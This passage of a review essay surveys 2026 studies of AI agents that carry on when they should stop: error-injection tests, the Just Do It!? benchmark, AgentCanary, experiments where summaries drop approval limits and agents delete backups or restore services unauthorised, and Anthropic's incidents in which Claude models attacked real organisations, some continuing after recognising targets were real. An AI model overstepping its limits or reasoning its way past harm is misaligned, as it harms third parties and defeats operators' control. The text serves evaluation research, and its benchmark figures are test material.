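This looks mostly like a change in ranking, because the requests were harmful whatever the agent believed about its abilities. But part of the increase came from greater ability. In some of the cases that changed from safe to unsafe, the notes had only corrected a formatting error that had previously stopped the agent from finishing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this explained 39 per cent of the changed cases in simulated household tasks. An agent that records its successes while it rebuilds its self-model could become both more capable and less inclined to stop.

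### Agents that carry on when they should stop

*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the test procedure above by making an agent's simulated tools return errors. GPT-3.5 behaved unsafely in 10 per cent of runs with no errors, 14 per cent with at most one, 32 per cent with at most two and 8 per cent with at most three. GPT-4's rate stayed between 4 and 10 per cent. The researchers suggest that frequent errors made GPT-3.5 abandon its task before it did any harm, while GPT-4 tended to stop early when it couldn't finish safely.

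Both models are far too old for these rates to describe current agents, and the percentages imply only about 50 runs per setting. The pattern is still useful to testers, because comparing only no errors with many errors would have missed the peak in between. Testers also need to record task loss, since GPT-3.5 may have been safest when it gave up. The errors were visible to GPT-3.5, so it had some evidence that its actions were failing. It is unclear whether it then ranked the task too high or misjudged the effects of its workarounds.

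The Microsoft-led *Just Do It!?* tests more broadly whether agents stop when a task is unsafe, unclear or impossible. Its 90 tasks include the swap partition that was larger than the disk. In another task, the user asks the agent to run "a script" that tidies a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents often picked one by its name and ran it without reading it, which deleted every file. Other tasks involve posting the contents of a file that turns out to contain a threat, or "protecting" confidential files by giving everyone full access to them.

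A language model judged whether each agent showed an intention to pursue the goal blindly and whether it carried the intention out.

| Model | Showed the intention | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| Computer-Use-Preview | 73.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% |
| o4-mini | 86.6% | 57.7% |
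| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% |
| Average | 80.8% | 41.3% |

The two smallest models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, did the least damage because they often failed to carry out what they intended. A test that counted only harm would have ranked them safest. Contradictory or impossible tasks produced the most bad intentions (87.4 per cent) and the fewest completions (28.9 per cent). The low completion rate is unsurprising, since nearly half of these tasks couldn't be completed.

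These rates don't show how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the tasks to provoke the behaviour and refined them in pilot runs. The judge agreed with human reviewers 93.75 per cent of the time on a sample of 48 runs, all by GPT-4.1. In that sample it flagged every bad intention the reviewers found, but about one in eleven of its flags was a false alarm.

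The rates also mix different failures. An agent that tries to create an impossible partition may be wrong about itself, while one that posts a threat may be wrong about the world because it missed the danger in the text. The clearest signs of a wrong ranking come from agents that noted a problem but went ahead because the user had asked. The researchers also describe agents whose actions diverged from their reasoning. Even a sound ranking in that reasoning might not have controlled what those agents did.

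Prompts that told agents to consider safety and feasibility, or to pause and reflect before acting, lowered the rates but left a substantial risk. A reminder can't help an agent that doesn't recognise the danger, and it may not be enough for one that recognises the danger but puts the request first.

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to separate some of these cases. It tests agents with working tools in an isolated environment that includes inboxes, web pages and virtual bank accounts. Most of the tasks involve an attacker, but one category covers unsafe behaviour that arises from an agent's own limitations when a task is ambiguous, underspecified or high-stakes. *AgentCanary* gives separate scores for whether the outcome was safe, whether the agent recognised the danger and whether it completed the task. These scores can distinguish an agent that avoids harm without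 noticing the danger from one that notices it and does harm anyway, or one that stays safe by refusing all the work.

In tests of twelve models, agents that avoided harm often failed to recognise the attacks they had faced. This finding is about attacks, so it may not hold for ambiguous tasks. But an agent that avoids harm without recognising the danger gives no evidence that it ranks safety first, and it may not avoid harm next time.

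### Losing track of the limits

An agent can rank its goals only if it still has all of them. Long tasks produce more text than fits in a model's context window, so the software running the model often replaces older text with a summary. The summary may keep the task but omit a limit, such as a requirement to wait for approval.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested the effect of such omissions on five models: gpt-5.6-luna, minimax-m2.7, hy4-preview, deepseek-v4-flash and glm-5.3-flash. In 1,800 simulated runs across 16 kinds of work, the models did jobs such as sorting email, moving data and restoring faulty software. They always had an authorised way to handle the task. The researchers varied whether the task was urgent, whether the agent's summary omitted the limits, and whether a forbidden action was technically possible. They counted a violation only if the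 agent did something unauthorised that had an effect. The table shows results for six kinds of work, with 300 runs in each row.

| Limits visible to the agent | Forbidden action possible | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| No | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9.3% |
| No | Yes | 55.0% |

The two zeros follow from the design, since an agent can't take a forbidden action that isn't available. The informative comparison is between the violation rates when a forbidden action was possible, which were 9.3 per cent with the limits visible and 55 per cent with them missing. Urgency had a smaller effect. With the limits missing, it raised the rate from 49.3 to 60.7 per cent, though the rate for minimax-m2.7 fell slightly. With the limits visible, the totals imply 13 violations in 150 runs without urgency and 15 in 150 with it.

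Ying and colleagues then tried ten new kinds of work, all with urgent tasks, missing limits and a forbidden action available. Agents violated the limits in 62 per cent of 250 runs, with rates ranging from 30 per cent for hy4-preview to 92 per cent for minimax-m2.7. There were no violations in another 250 runs of the same tasks with the limits visible. By the $3/n$ rule, the true violation rate with visible limits could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent. That bound could be higher, because the runs were five repetitions of 50 model-task combinations and so were not fully independent.

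The problem was summaries that omitted the limits, not summarising itself. On four of these tasks, agents given a summary that kept the limits had no violations in 100 runs, while agents given a summary without them had violations in 87 per cent of runs. The researchers had chosen tasks with high violation rates, so 87 per cent is not typical. They recommend storing limits separately from the task history so that no summary can drop them.

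When the agents could see the limits, they usually put them ahead of an urgent task. Most violations therefore came from missing information rather than from ranking the task above the limits. For example, one agent restored an older version of a live service without waiting for the release owner's approval because the agent's summary no longer included the approval requirement. The violations didn't come from a wrong self-model either, at least in the narrow sense, because the agents' commands did what the agents expected.

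This interpretation may be too generous. Some of the forbidden actions were irreversible, such as deleting a backup, and a cautious agent might have asked before taking them even without an explicit rule. The experiment can't show whether an agent assumed it had permission or gave too little weight to the possible harm. The 9.3 per cent of runs in which agents violated visible limits are better evidence of a wrong ranking, although some of those agents may have misunderstood the limits.

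### Tests that reached real systems

An agent can correctly predict that a command will work and still be wrong about whom it will affect. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into fictional companies' systems to find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the exercises. In six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

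For most of each run, the models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. Like the Mars Polar Lander's computer, they started from a false assumption about where they were. Their commands worked, but because of this mistake they wrongly predicted where the effects would occur.

The models responded differently to evidence that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real in all four of its runs and continued each time. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and never reconsidered. Code it released ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic cautions that these incidents were not a controlled comparison, so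 they can't establish that newer models behave better.

The internal model's behaviour is consistent with a sound ranking and a wrong belief, since it stopped when it corrected the belief, though it had already done harm by then. Opus 4.7's behaviour is harder to interpret. It continued after recognising that the systems were real, which suggests that it ranked the exercise above the possible harm. But according to Anthropic, it thought attacking them was part of the challenge, in which case it may have been wrong about what it was allowed to do.

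Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their goals match what people want. The blogger thezvi disagrees in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, arguing that Claude should have realised it was acting in the real world and alerted Anthropic, and that its failure to do so matters more than the faulty setup. Anthropic moved closer to that view a month after its first report, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Besides poor operational security, the report names motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also covers an incident in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a mistaken belief that it was offline probably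 can't explain what it did.

Motivated reasoning makes it harder to tell a wrong belief from a wrong ranking. If an agent accepts weak evidence that it is in a simulation because that conclusion lets it finish its task, its ranking has distorted its beliefs. Telling it the truth might then change its behaviour in one run without correcting the underlying tendency. Testers could check for this by giving an agent equally strong evidence for and against continuing and seeing whether it accepts one kind more readily.

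Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others of similar severity. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access for its own investigation.

According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its exercise impossible, and it tried and failed eight times to leave. It then looked for other ways to finish and attacked a real organisation's machine. It considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party in only 1 per cent of its reasoning steps. When Anthropic questioned the model later, it answered 79 per cent of the time that the target had been built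 for the exercise, and the rest of the time that the target was a real machine included in the exercise. The model may have reconstructed these answers afterwards, but they agree with the reasoning recorded during the run. The incident is mainly evidence that the model had a wrong belief about the target. It is weaker evidence that the model put the task first, because the model tried to stop before it did any harm and had no working way to do so.
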